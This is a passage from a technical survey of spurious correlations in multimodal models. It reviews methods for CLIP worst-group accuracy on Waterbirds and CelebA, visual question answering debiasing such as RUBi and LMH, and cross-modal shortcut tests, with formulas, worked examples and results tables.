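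The loss poses a different problem because it depends on the other captions in the batch. Suppose an image scores 3 with its own caption and 1 with every other caption, after division by the temperature. With three other captions in the batch, the image's half of the loss is $-\log\frac{e^3}{e^3+3e}=0.34$. If one of those three is identical to the image's own caption, because the batch contains a second waterbird, it also scores 3 and the loss rises to $-\log\frac{e^3}{2e^3+2e}=0.82$. Group DRO would then give the image's group more weight, although the model handles the image no worse than before. Varma and colleagues avoided this by classifying images against a fixed list of class names.

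CLIP's prompt embeddings act as a kind of last layer. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) point out that zero-shot classification is a special case of linear classification, with the prompt embeddings as weights. A developer can replace these weights with trained ones, train the prompts that produce them, or keep the prompts and change the image embeddings.

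### Bias in the prompt embedding

The prompt embeddings are the classifier's weights, so anything they learned from pretraining captions affects every prediction. One example is the link between "landbird" and land backgrounds that Ye and colleagues described.

Lu and colleagues' simplified model of the data shows how large the effect can be. Each image embedding has a spurious coordinate with mean *a* and a core coordinate with mean *y*, where the attribute *a* and the label *y* are each +1 or −1. The prompts give the spurious coordinate a weight of 1 and the core coordinate a weight of β. If both coordinates have a variance of 1, accuracy in the group with label *y* and attribute *a* is

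$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta+ya}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 0.5, accuracy is 91% when the attribute matches the label and 33% when it does not. The model has never seen the target dataset, so group sizes there play no part in this failure.

The background explains only part of zero-shot CLIP's poor worst-group accuracy, however. Yang and colleagues report that on Waterbirds, the unmodified ViT-L/14 model correctly classifies 99.3% of landbirds on land, 90.2% of landbirds on water, 55.6% of waterbirds on water and 34.0% of waterbirds on land. The wrong background lowers accuracy by 9 points for landbirds and 22 for waterbirds. But the model gets almost half of the waterbirds wrong even on water, so its errors come mostly from a bias toward the answer "landbird". Rewording the prompts might shift that bias without changing how much the background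 matters.

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two groups of images in which the bird and background don't match, using a distance that accounts for how spread out each group is. In a ViT-L/14 model, the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" was closer to landbirds on water than to waterbirds on land.

Naming the background in the prompt gives inconsistent results. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) reports that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.6% to 55.9% with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. When Lu and colleagues tried it with ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 31.9% to 10.4%.

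Text can also protect against bias. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP's text embeddings can be ambiguous, for example for words with several meanings, but are less affected by spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings. A plausible reason is that a prompt carries only the associations of the pretraining data, whereas a trained classifier also learns those of the target dataset.

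### Contrastive adapters

Zhang and Ré leave CLIP frozen and train a small network, called an adapter, on its image embeddings. For an embedding *u*, the adapter computes

$$f(u)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1u)$$

where $W_1$ shortens the vector, usually to 128 numbers, σ sets the negative ones to zero and $W_2$ restores the original length. The prediction is the class whose prompt is closest to *f*(*u*). The adapter has about 1% as many parameters as a ResNet-50.

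Ordinary training of an adapter can make matters worse. Zhang and Ré noticed that low worst-group accuracy goes together with large distances between images of the same class from different groups, and that ordinary training does not always shorten these distances. They therefore added a loss that compares images with one another:

1. Choose an anchor image that the frozen model misclassifies.
2. Choose *P* positives, which are images of the same class that the frozen model classifies correctly.
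3. Choose negatives from the images of other classes whose embeddings are closest to the anchor's.
4. Train the adapter to pull the anchor towards the positives and away from the negatives.

For an anchor *u*, with positives *p* and negatives *m*, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{\hat f(u)^{\top}\hat f(p)/\tau}}{e^{\hat f(u)^{\top}\hat f(p)/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{\hat f(u)^{\top}\hat f(m)/\tau}}$$

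where $\hat f$ is the adapter's output scaled to length one. On Waterbirds, a typical anchor would be a waterbird on land, with waterbirds on water as positives and landbirds on land as negatives. A classification loss against the prompts keeps each class near its description, and its batches contain equal numbers of initially correct and initially misclassified images.

Like JTT, Zhang and Ré's method uses a model's errors to find the rare groups, and it needs a class label for every training image and group labels for validation. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they took the initial predictions from clusters of image embeddings because these worked better than text prompts.

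The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent. ERM here means training on the frozen embeddings without regard to groups.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 | 74.0 | 25.7 | 62.1 |
| Linear classifier, ERM | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Adapter, ERM | 60.8 | 36.1 | 78.4 | 36.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting, subsampled | 63.9 | 76.9 | 51.9 | 76.3 |
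| Deep feature reweighting, upsampled | 51.3 | 89.6 | 65.9 | 83.7 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 84.6 |

On CelebA, the contrastive adapter is within a point of upsampled deep feature reweighting. Its lead on Waterbirds is large, but deep feature reweighting used inferred groups there. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% with true group labels and an ordinary ResNet-50. Zhang and Ré had a validation set with group labels that they could have used to refit the last layer, but they used it only to choose settings. Their comparison therefore shows that adapters are better when the groups are inferred, but not which method is better when the groups are known.

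The method's advantage also depends on imbalance in the data. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs with groups of nearly equal size, the ordinary adapter scored 70.7% and the contrastive one 62.0% with the ResNet-50 encoder.

Adapters need little data because the pretrained embeddings already contain most of the necessary information. Trained on only 100 Waterbirds images, one of them from the smallest group, the contrastive adapter beat zero-shot classification by 20.8 points in the worst group. A ResNet-50 trained with a leading image-only method fell 17.6 points below it.

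### Training the prompts

Prompt tuning freezes both encoders and replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors $v_1,\dots,v_M$. The prompt for class *i* becomes $[v_1,\dots,v_M,c_i]$, where $c_i$ represents the class name. This changes the last layer, but the text encoder still computes its weights.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with ViT-L/14, ordinary prompt tuning lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 82.9% to 23.9%, while raising average accuracy from 85.8% to 94.4%. A linear classifier had the same problem. On Waterbirds, prompt tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 58.4%. Both results make sense if training replaces CLIP's own associations with those of the dataset. Zero-shot CLIP did badly on Waterbirds and fairly well on CelebA, so its accuracy had further to fall on CelebA.

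Jiang and colleagues' remedy, debiased prompt tuning, uses CLIP to infer the groups and then weights them much as the older methods do. If group *g* has $N_g$ images and the model gives the correct class an average probability of $\bar p_g$ on them, each image in the group has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big]$$

The method then rescales the weights so that every class has the same total, and updates them gradually from batch to batch. With η = 0, this is ordinary group balancing. A larger η gives more weight to groups on which the model performs worse. Suppose that η is 2, and that the model assigns the correct class an average probability of 0.4 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.9 for the 1,057 on water. Each waterbird on land then gets about 51 times the weight of one on water, and the land group gets 73% of the total weight for waterbirds.

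The paper also adapts group DRO, an objective designed for single-modality classifiers, to prompt tuning, using true group labels for training and validation. With ViT-L/14, it did slightly better than debiased prompt tuning, which was designed for CLIP and had no annotated groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 87.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.4% for debiased prompt tuning.

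Group DRO had done poorly when Varma and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuning on captions. They used inferred groups and trained a whole image encoder, which can easily memorise rare examples. Here, group DRO had correct group labels and trained only six or 12 vectors. Because group DRO depends heavily on regularisation, the small number of parameters probably helped, along with the correct labels.

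*Project Probe Aggregate* (2025) also infers the groups, and it trains less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. On five benchmarks, it had higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that train without group labels.

### Shifting image embeddings

Lu and colleagues train nothing at all. They use a prompt such as "a photo with a water background" to find the direction of the spurious attribute, and move the image embeddings the opposite way. For an image with attribute *a* and embedding *h*, the correction is

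$$h\leftarrow h-\lambda_av_a,\qquad v_a=\frac{\phi_T(t_a)}{\lVert\phi_T(t_a)\rVert},\qquad \lambda_a=\mathbb{E}\big[h^{\top}v_a\big]$$

where $\phi_T(t_a)$ is the embedding of the prompt for the attribute, and the average runs over images with that attribute. All images on water therefore move by the same amount, and their positions relative to one another do not change. An earlier method, RoboShot, removes each image's entire component along the spurious direction. This distorts the embeddings and, in Lu and colleagues' analysis, works well only if the prompt captures the attribute almost perfectly.

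In the simplified model with β = 0.5, the shift cancels the average effect of the background, and accuracy becomes 67% in every group, which is a rise for the mismatched groups and a fall for the matched ones. The trade-off was much better in the real experiment on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, where worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 78.8% and average accuracy from 83.7% to 84.1%.

That result requires the true background of each test image, which group DRO does not need at test time. A second version infers the background with CLIP. Its worst-group accuracy was 61.6% with ViT-L/14 and 34.1% with ResNet-50, the latter slightly below the unmodified model. If CLIP mistakes land for water, the method shifts the image's embedding in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues closed most of the gap for a smaller model, ViT-B/32, by training a separate network to recognise backgrounds from 1,000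 labelled images.

The wording of the attribute prompts also affects accuracy. With inferred backgrounds, ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy ranged from 56.1% to 67.6% across three templates. With the true backgrounds, it ranged only from 69.6% to 71.4%, so most of the sensitivity to wording seems to come from inferring the attribute.

Lu and colleagues compared their method with other zero-shot methods, not with group DRO or last-layer retraining. The next table compares results from the separate experiments for ViT-L/14. The comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues' zero-shot model started about 11 points lower on Waterbirds than Jiang and colleagues'.

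| Method | Class labels | Group or attribute labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO on prompts | Training | Training and validation | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Contrastive adapter | Training | Validation | 86.9% | 84.6% |
| Debiased prompt tuning | Training | None | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| Shift with true attributes | None | Test images | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Shift with inferred attributes | None | None | 61.6% | 82.0% |

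Class labels seem to matter more than group labels here. The three methods that train on class labels score within a point of one another on Waterbirds, well above the two that do not. On CelebA the differences are small, perhaps because CLIP recognises gender reliably.

### Density and linear structure

Density-aware translation, a method by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, builds on the observation that common kinds of image cluster near the centre of CLIP's embedding space, while rare ones lie farther out. It collects a set of reference images for each group and measures how isolated a new image is from each set. To compute this measure, *D*, it divides the distance from the image to its *k*-th nearest reference image by the same distance for each of its neighbours, then averages the ratios. It then divides the image's similarity to the group's prompt by $(D+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}$, where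 ε is a tiny constant and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose an image of a landbird on water has a similarity of 0.30 to the prompt for waterbirds on water and 0.28 to the correct prompt. If *D* is 2.0 for the wrong group and 1.1 for the correct group, and λ is 1, the scores become 0.15 and 0.25. The full method also averages the scores across backgrounds before choosing a class.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call this zero-shot because no parameters change, and they report consistent gains in worst-group and average accuracy. But the reference set comes from the training or validation data, and every image in it needs class and attribute labels. A variant infers the attribute with CLIP but still sorts the reference images by class. Someone with chest X-rays and free-text reports would have to label at least a small set first.

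*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) uses another regularity in the embeddings, which is that the embedding of an object pasted onto a background is close to the sum of the embeddings of the object and the background. Over 300,000 composites, the average cosine similarity between the composite's embedding and this sum, with a ViT-B/16 encoder, was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer contrastive model. It was 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on class labels. Part of the difference may arise because contrastive embeddings occupy a narrow region. If any two images had a similarity of 0.7, an image would score 0.76 against the sum of two unrelated ones.

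If the background is roughly an added vector, averaging over many backgrounds should cancel what is specific to each one. Zaazou and Thomas paste an object *x* onto *K* random backgrounds $b_k$ and average the embeddings from a frozen copy of the encoder *g*:

$$\bar z=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g(x\text{ on }b_k),\qquad \text{anchor}=\frac{\bar z}{\lVert\bar z\rVert}$$

The encoder is then fine-tuned until it places the object near this anchor on any background. A linear classifier trained on the new features exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds even when every training image had a matching background, a case where reweighting cannot help.

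The method needs no group labels or reference set from the target data, but it needs at least about 50 cut-out objects and the knowledge that the background is the problem. The Waterbirds result also somewhat overstates its robustness, because the training composites used birds and backgrounds from the same two collections as Waterbirds. When the researchers replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, the encoder still reached 90.2% on a similar synthetic task but only 11.7% on real photographs. With the proper anchors, robustness carried over to real photographs of animals and vehicles.

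### Model size, training data and balance

Developers who use CLIP without any correction can still choose which model to use. In their July 2026 study of 194 public models, Sarridis and colleagues computed rank correlations between properties of the models and their zero-shot results:

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
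| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

With a larger set of prompt templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19, still far below the 0.49 for data size. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Three models within about two points of one another on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

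Larger models tend to be newer and to have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Increasing size raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, it raised worst-group accuracy in 12 and lowered it in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. This may be because larger models get better at using context, which helps only if the context is right. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy in the group where both the background and the extra object matched the car, but only 0.16 in the group where both were misleading. For data size, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54.

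The evidence that data size matters is weaker than it appears in the table, because some of the correlation probably comes from models trained on very small datasets. Models trained on 13 million unfiltered pairs scored 21.2% on UrbanCars, but they scored only 3.8% on ImageNet, so they could hardly recognise anything. Setlur and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that more pretraining data did not change zero-shot performance under spurious correlations.

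Sarridis and colleagues also credit curation with gains of up to 25 points, based on averages of 78.7% for models trained on a filtered dataset and 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered one of similar size. But the filtered dataset had also gone through a process called reinforcement, and models trained on data from the same kind of filter without reinforcement averaged 62.8%. For another two datasets of a billion images each, one filtered and one unfiltered, the average was 62.0% in both cases. Filtering may help, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which datasets one compares.

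Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied balancing, which is different from filtering for quality, in *CLIP the Bias*. Their algorithm targets two kinds of bias in the pretraining data. Representation bias means that one group, such as men, appears more often overall. Association bias means that a group appears more often with something else, such as an occupation, which makes it a spurious correlation in the sense used here. Fine-tuning on balanced data worked well against representation bias but less well against association bias. Balancing also tended to improve classification but could harm retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a text or the reverse, although better data and architectures reduced the harm. Like group DRO, balancing requires someone to choose the relevant attributes in advance.

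### Whether CLIP links hair colour with gender

Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments because they found that CLIP's accuracy did not drop for blond men. They give no figures. Others report a gap between average and worst-group accuracy in zero-shot CLIP:

| Experiment | Encoder | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 81.9% | 74.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 69.7% |
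| Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 71.9% | 62.1% |
| Lu and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 85.8% | 82.9% |

(Zhang and Ré's introduction mentions a worst-group accuracy of 6.0% on CelebA, which would be a severe bias, but in their results that figure belongs to Living-17.)

The gaps range from 3 to 12 points, but worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 varies by 21 points between papers. The choice of prompts, and perhaps of pretrained weights, therefore matters more than the gap.

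These results do not necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues, because the tables do not show which of the four groups had the lowest accuracy. If a prompt makes CLIP predict "blond" too often, for instance, it could do worst on non-blond women, particularly those with light brown hair, and still do well on blond men. Separate accuracies for blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women would identify the worst group.

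Lu and colleagues' correction is some indirect evidence that gender does matter. Shifting the embeddings along the directions for "male" and "female" raised worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 from 73.4% to 84.6%. It also raised average accuracy by 5 points, so part of the benefit may have come from moving the boundary between the two answers. Pretrained CLIP probably has a weak link between hair colour and gender, which some prompts bring out more than others. Training on CelebA without regard to groups produces a much stronger link; the linear classifiers trained this way had worst-group accuracies of only 11.9% and 28.3%.

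## Shortcuts that combine the question and the image

In zero-shot classification, the text only names the classes. In visual question answering (VQA), the text is a question about the image, and it changes from one example to the next. A VQA model can therefore rely on a shortcut in the question alone, in the image alone, or in a combination of cues from both, called a cross-modal shortcut. Most VQA debiasing methods correct only for shortcuts in the question, so cross-modal shortcuts can remain.

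### Why correcting one modality can miss a shortcut

Suppose a training set contains pictures of men with a racket or a surfboard, and has 100 examples for each combination of question and object. The table shows how often the correct answer is "yes".

| Question | Racket in the picture | Surfboard in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the man playing tennis?" | 95% | 5% |
| "Is the man surfing?" | 5% | 95% |

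The question and the object together predict the answer 95% of the time, but neither predicts it alone, since "yes" is right half the time in each row and each column. A model can match the word "tennis" to the racket without checking what the man is doing, but it will then be wrong about a man buying a racket in a shop.

Balancing the data by one modality doesn't help. Grouping the examples by question and answer gives four groups of 100, each with 95 examples that fit the shortcut and five that don't. Grouping by object and answer gives the same numbers. The exceptions are separated from the other examples only if the developer groups by question, object and answer together. Group DRO could then work on the resulting eight groups.

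Real data contain far too many combinations for this. VQA v2 is a large dataset of questions about photographs. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) labelled each of its examples with a question type, a keyword and an object in the picture. Their training set has 461,124 examples and 183,683 different combinations, or about 2.5 examples per combination, even before they are divided by answer.

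### Training against a question-only model

VQA researchers have usually treated the task as classification over a fixed list of common answers, often about 3,000. The answer can often be guessed from the question alone. In the first version of the dataset, "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is" (Ma, Wang and colleagues, *Robust Visual Question Answering*, 2023). VQA v2 paired almost every question with a second, similar picture that has a different answer, but a model given only the question still gets about 44% of the test questions right (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, *RUBi*, 2019).

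RUBi uses such a model during training. A question-only branch computes a number between 0 and 1 for every possible answer, and multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers:

$$f_{\text{RUBi}}(v,q)=f(v,q)\odot\sigma(n(q))$$

Here $f(v,q)$ contains the main model's scores for image *v* and question *q*, $n(q)$ is the output of the branch, σ maps each value of $n(q)$ to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each answer's score by the corresponding mapped value. The main loss uses this product, and the developer removes the branch after training.

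In the paper's example, the question-only branch has learned that bananas are usually yellow. For a yellow banana, it raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from this case. For a green banana, the branch favours the wrong answer, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. This is similar to giving exceptions more weight, as Learning from Failure does, except that the biased model here receives only the question.

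Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the biased model first and then combine its probabilities with the main model's. For VQA, their biased model sees only the question type, which is one of 65 opening phrases such as "What color is". If *p* and *b* are the two models' probabilities for the possible answers, the simplest combination is

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}(\log p+\log b)$$

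which multiplies the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose *b* is 0.80 for "yellow", 0.15 for "green" and 0.05 for "white". If the main model has no preference, the combination already gives "yellow" a probability of 0.80, so a yellow banana teaches it little. For a green banana, the main model has to favour "green" over "yellow" by more than 5 to 1 before the combined answer is right. At test time, the main model answers alone.

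A second version learns how far to trust the biased model on each example *x*:

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}(\log p+g(x)\log b)$$

where $g(x)$ is never negative. Training can set $g(x)$ to zero, in which case the main model simply absorbs the bias. The full method, known as LMH, therefore adds the penalty $w\,H(\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b))$. *H* is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely, and *w* sets the strength. The penalty keeps the biased model's contribution from fading away.

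None of this removes a purely cross-modal shortcut. In the example of rackets and surfboards, *b* is 0.5 for both answers, so adding $\log b$ changes nothing and the main model trains as usual. In practice, the question often predicts part of the answer. Suppose "tennis" is right for 41% of "What sport" questions, and for 98% of those with a racket in the picture. Clark and colleagues treat each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no decision, so for the simplest combination to reach 98%, the main model must supply odds of

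$$\frac{0.98/0.02}{0.41/0.59}\approx 70$$

in favour of "tennis", or a probability of 98.6%. It still learns to answer "tennis" when it sees a racket.

### What the VQA-CP benchmark measured

Researchers tested these methods mainly on VQA-CP, which redistributes the examples of VQA v2 so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For "What sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. RUBi raised its baseline's accuracy from 38.5% to 47.1%, while sampling the answers to each question type equally often reached 42.1%. LMH raised the accuracy of UpDown, a standard VQA model, from 39.2% to 52.1%, while weighting the examples by how badly LMH's biased model did on them reached 40.1%.

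Clark and colleagues illustrate a weakness of such weights with a three-label language task. They added a token that usually ruled out one label without identifying the right one. The biased model then gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. Reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the simplest combination raised it to 77.3%.

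The large gains on VQA-CP are less impressive than they look. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) points out that answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test, and the reverse. A model can therefore score well by avoiding the answers that were common in training. To show this, the researchers built a method that ignores the image and, for each question type, draws an answer at random with a probability inversely proportional to its frequency in training. It got 83% of yes-or-no questions right, more than any published method.

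The next table shows percent accuracy on VQA-CP by answer type. The last column shows accuracy on questions held out from the training set, where the answers common in training are still common.

| Method | All | Yes or no | Number | Other | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for RUBi | 38.5 | 42.9 | 12.8 | 43.2 | – |
| RUBi | 47.1 | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 | – |
| LMH | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | – |
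| UpDown | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| UpDown with its top answer forbidden | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| Random answers, inverted | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| UpDown with random images | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

RUBi's gain comes entirely from yes-or-no and number questions, which are the easiest to get right by inverting the training answers. LMH also improved on the other questions, beating UpDown by about 3 points.

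Teney and colleagues proposed the random-image method in the last row as a simple baseline. It pairs each question with a picture from another example and penalises the model for giving the original answer a high probability. It had the best overall score in the table, but lost 10.5 points on the held-out training questions. With a weaker penalty it lost 5.4 points there and gained 2.0 on "other" questions, which they took as a sign of some real improvement.

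Most teams missed this trade-off because they measured ordinary performance after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and inverting them has little effect. Most also chose their settings on the test set because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Clark and colleagues acknowledge doing this for LMH.

### Rules mined from words and objects

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts in the original VQA v2 data, including cross-modal ones:

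1. Record each training example as a set containing the words in the question, the objects that a detector finds in the picture, and the answer.
2. Find the combinations that occur in at least about eight examples.
3. Turn each combination that includes an answer into a rule that predicts the answer from the words and objects. Keep the rule if it is right on at least 30% of the training examples it matches.
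4. Where several rules have the same words and objects, keep the most accurate. Drop a longer rule if a shorter one gives the same answer more accurately.

This produced about 1.12 million rules. Around 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the rest, about 90%, use both. The total overstates the variety because many rules differ by a single word, and there are more ways to combine words with objects than to use either alone. A more informative measure is the most accurate rule for each example, which used both words and objects 91.8% of the time.

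One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains the words "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It matches 667 training examples and is right on 98.1% of them. On the validation data, it is right on 288 of 291 matches. In one exception, the question is which sport the field in the background is for, and the answer is soccer.

The researchers then built a test called VQA-CounterExamples from the 63,298 validation questions, out of 214,354, for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. Another 147,681 questions are easy, meaning that at least one rule gives the right answer, and the remaining 3,375 match no rule. The next table shows accuracies in percent for models trained on VQA v2, except in the last column, where the models were trained on VQA-CP. Each debiasing method was added to UpDown.

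| Method | All questions | Counterexamples | Easy questions | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 | 39.74 |
| RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 | 44.23 |
| LMH | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 | 52.05 |
| LMH with CSS | 53.55 | 34.36 | 62.08 | 58.95 |
| Learning from Failure | 63.57 | 34.27 | 76.60 | 39.49 |
| Random images | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 | 55.37 |

The debiasing methods gained between 4.5 and 19.2 points on VQA-CP, except for Learning from Failure, which had no gain. None gained more than half a point on the counterexamples. LMH combined with CSS, which adds synthetic counterfactual examples to the training data, lost 9.97 points overall.

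The small differences between methods are not very stable either. When the researchers replaced the detected objects with COCO's own labels, LMH with CSS fell below UpDown on the counterexamples. On the first version of VQA, the random-images method also fell below UpDown on the counterexamples, while LMH gained 1.1 points on them but lost 3.1 overall. Only Learning from Failure improved on the counterexamples in all three tests without losing overall accuracy, and it gained just 0.3 to 0.4 points on them each time. Its biased network takes both the question and the image as input, so it can in principle learn a cross-modal shortcut.

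The near-zero gains could have causes other than cross-modal shortcuts. A counterexample contradicts every matching rule, including those that use only words, so a method that reduced question bias should have improved at least slightly here too. The results also support Teney and colleagues' explanation that the methods were mostly inverting the answers in VQA-CP. Alternatively, VQA v2's paired pictures may have already removed much of the question bias, leaving the methods less to correct.

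A model can also score low on the counterexamples for reasons other than a shortcut. The set contains few yes-or-no questions and many that begin with "what", "where" or "why", which have more possible answers. Some examples are in the set by mistake, such as one where the detector labeled a scooter as a skateboard.

Comparing the rules with models' answers gives more direct evidence. One rule predicts "skateboarding" from the words "sport", "this" and "what" and a skateboard in the picture. UpDown and VilBERT, a larger pretrained model, gave that answer for all 31 matching validation questions, including the four where it was wrong. A question-only model never gave it. The researchers picked this rule and others like it from a very large number because they agreed perfectly with the models' answers, and some match only a handful of questions. The rules therefore show that such shortcuts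 probably exist, but not how common they are.

ViLBERT scored 39.2% on the counterexamples, 5.3 points higher than UpDown. This gain was much larger than that of any debiasing method. Dancette and colleagues suggest that pretraining on outside data may explain it.

LMH could probably be adapted to cross-modal shortcuts. Its formula works with any biased model, so a developer could use a classifier built from the mined rules, which gets 42.3% of the validation questions right. In the racket example, such a classifier would give the usual answer a probability of 95%, so the main model would have to learn from the exceptions.

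Si and colleagues later built nine test sets, each containing rare answers for one kind of cue. Four use only the question, two use only objects, and three combine them. LMH improved on UpDown in only a few of the nine. The combined sets could still miss shortcuts in which neither cue predicts the answer alone, because Si and colleagues chose the keyword and the object separately, by how strongly each is associated with the answer, and then joined them. In the opening example, the word "tennis" and the racket are associated with "yes" only in combination.

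### Correcting text and images separately

Recent work has moved from correcting the question to correcting both inputs. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, fine-tuned two generative models to detect sarcasm and classify sentiment in tweets with pictures. In the sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs appear unusually often with the label "sarcastic".

Their method masks the words that a language model considers important to the meaning, and the parts of the picture that the model attends to most. What is left should be mere context. The simplest version runs the model on the full tweet, on the leftover text without a picture, and on the leftover picture without text. If the resulting probabilities are $p_0$, $p_t$ and $p_i$, the corrected scores are

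$$\tilde p=p_0-\alpha p_i-\beta p_t$$

with α and β chosen on validation data. The full version trains three models, called experts. One trains as usual, and the other two also learn to give the wrong label when they see only leftover text or only a leftover picture. A router decides which experts to use for each tweet.

The table compares both versions with earlier methods that correct only the text. Accuracies are in percent, averaged over five runs.

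| Method | Sarcasm, Qwen2-VL | Sarcasm, InternVL2.5 | Sentiment, Qwen2-VL | Sentiment, InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.74 | 85.76 | 69.79 | 71.02 |
| Text-only correction | 87.55 | 85.96 | 71.02 | 71.08 |
| Subtraction for both inputs | 87.68 | 86.34 | 71.46 | 71.52 |
| Text and image experts | 88.42 | 86.84 | 72.08 | 71.86 |

The experts beat text-only correction by 0.8 to 1.1 points in every column, a consistent but small lead given standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points. The full version takes about three times as much computation as the base model in both training and use. On sarcasm with Qwen2-VL, the image expert alone reached 87.13% and the text expert alone 87.05%, so correcting both inputs seems to help.

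The router is the weak point. In the published breakdown for sarcasm, it sent 2,233 of the 2,409 test tweets to the ordinary expert alone, and it correctly identified only 6.5% of the tweets that needed just an image correction. With ideal routing, Qwen2-VL's accuracy would be 92.40%, but ideal routing depends on knowing the correct label, so no real router could be expected to reach that figure.

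Wu and colleagues correct the two modalities separately, using leftover inputs that each have the other modality removed. In the racket example, the model would give "yes" a probability of 50% from the text alone and from the picture alone, so subtracting these predictions would not change its choice. The test tweets also come from the same collections as the training tweets, so many of the same shortcuts still work on them. Higher accuracy on these tweets is therefore only indirect evidence that the models rely on shortcuts less.

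### Newer tests

Recent tests of multimodal models also tend to examine one input at a time. *GridVQA-X* (2026) generates synthetic questions that isolate keyword shortcuts and background shortcuts. *Chimera* (2025) compares 15 models' answers with and without a usable picture and reports that larger models rely slightly less on the wording.

Question bias is still common. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had scored every question. The model's score rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, two benchmarks with templated questions. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". When the researchers fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates,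 its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it.

Removing such patterns doesn't rule out a cross-modal shortcut. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) introduces VAD-R, a test of whether models recognise questions that a picture cannot answer. Classifiers that saw only the question or only the image scored 48.2% and 47.6%, close to guessing. That is a large improvement on one part of an earlier benchmark, where the question text alone separated the two classes perfectly. But the racket data would pass the same check, since accuracy is 50% with either input alone, even though it is 95% with the pair.

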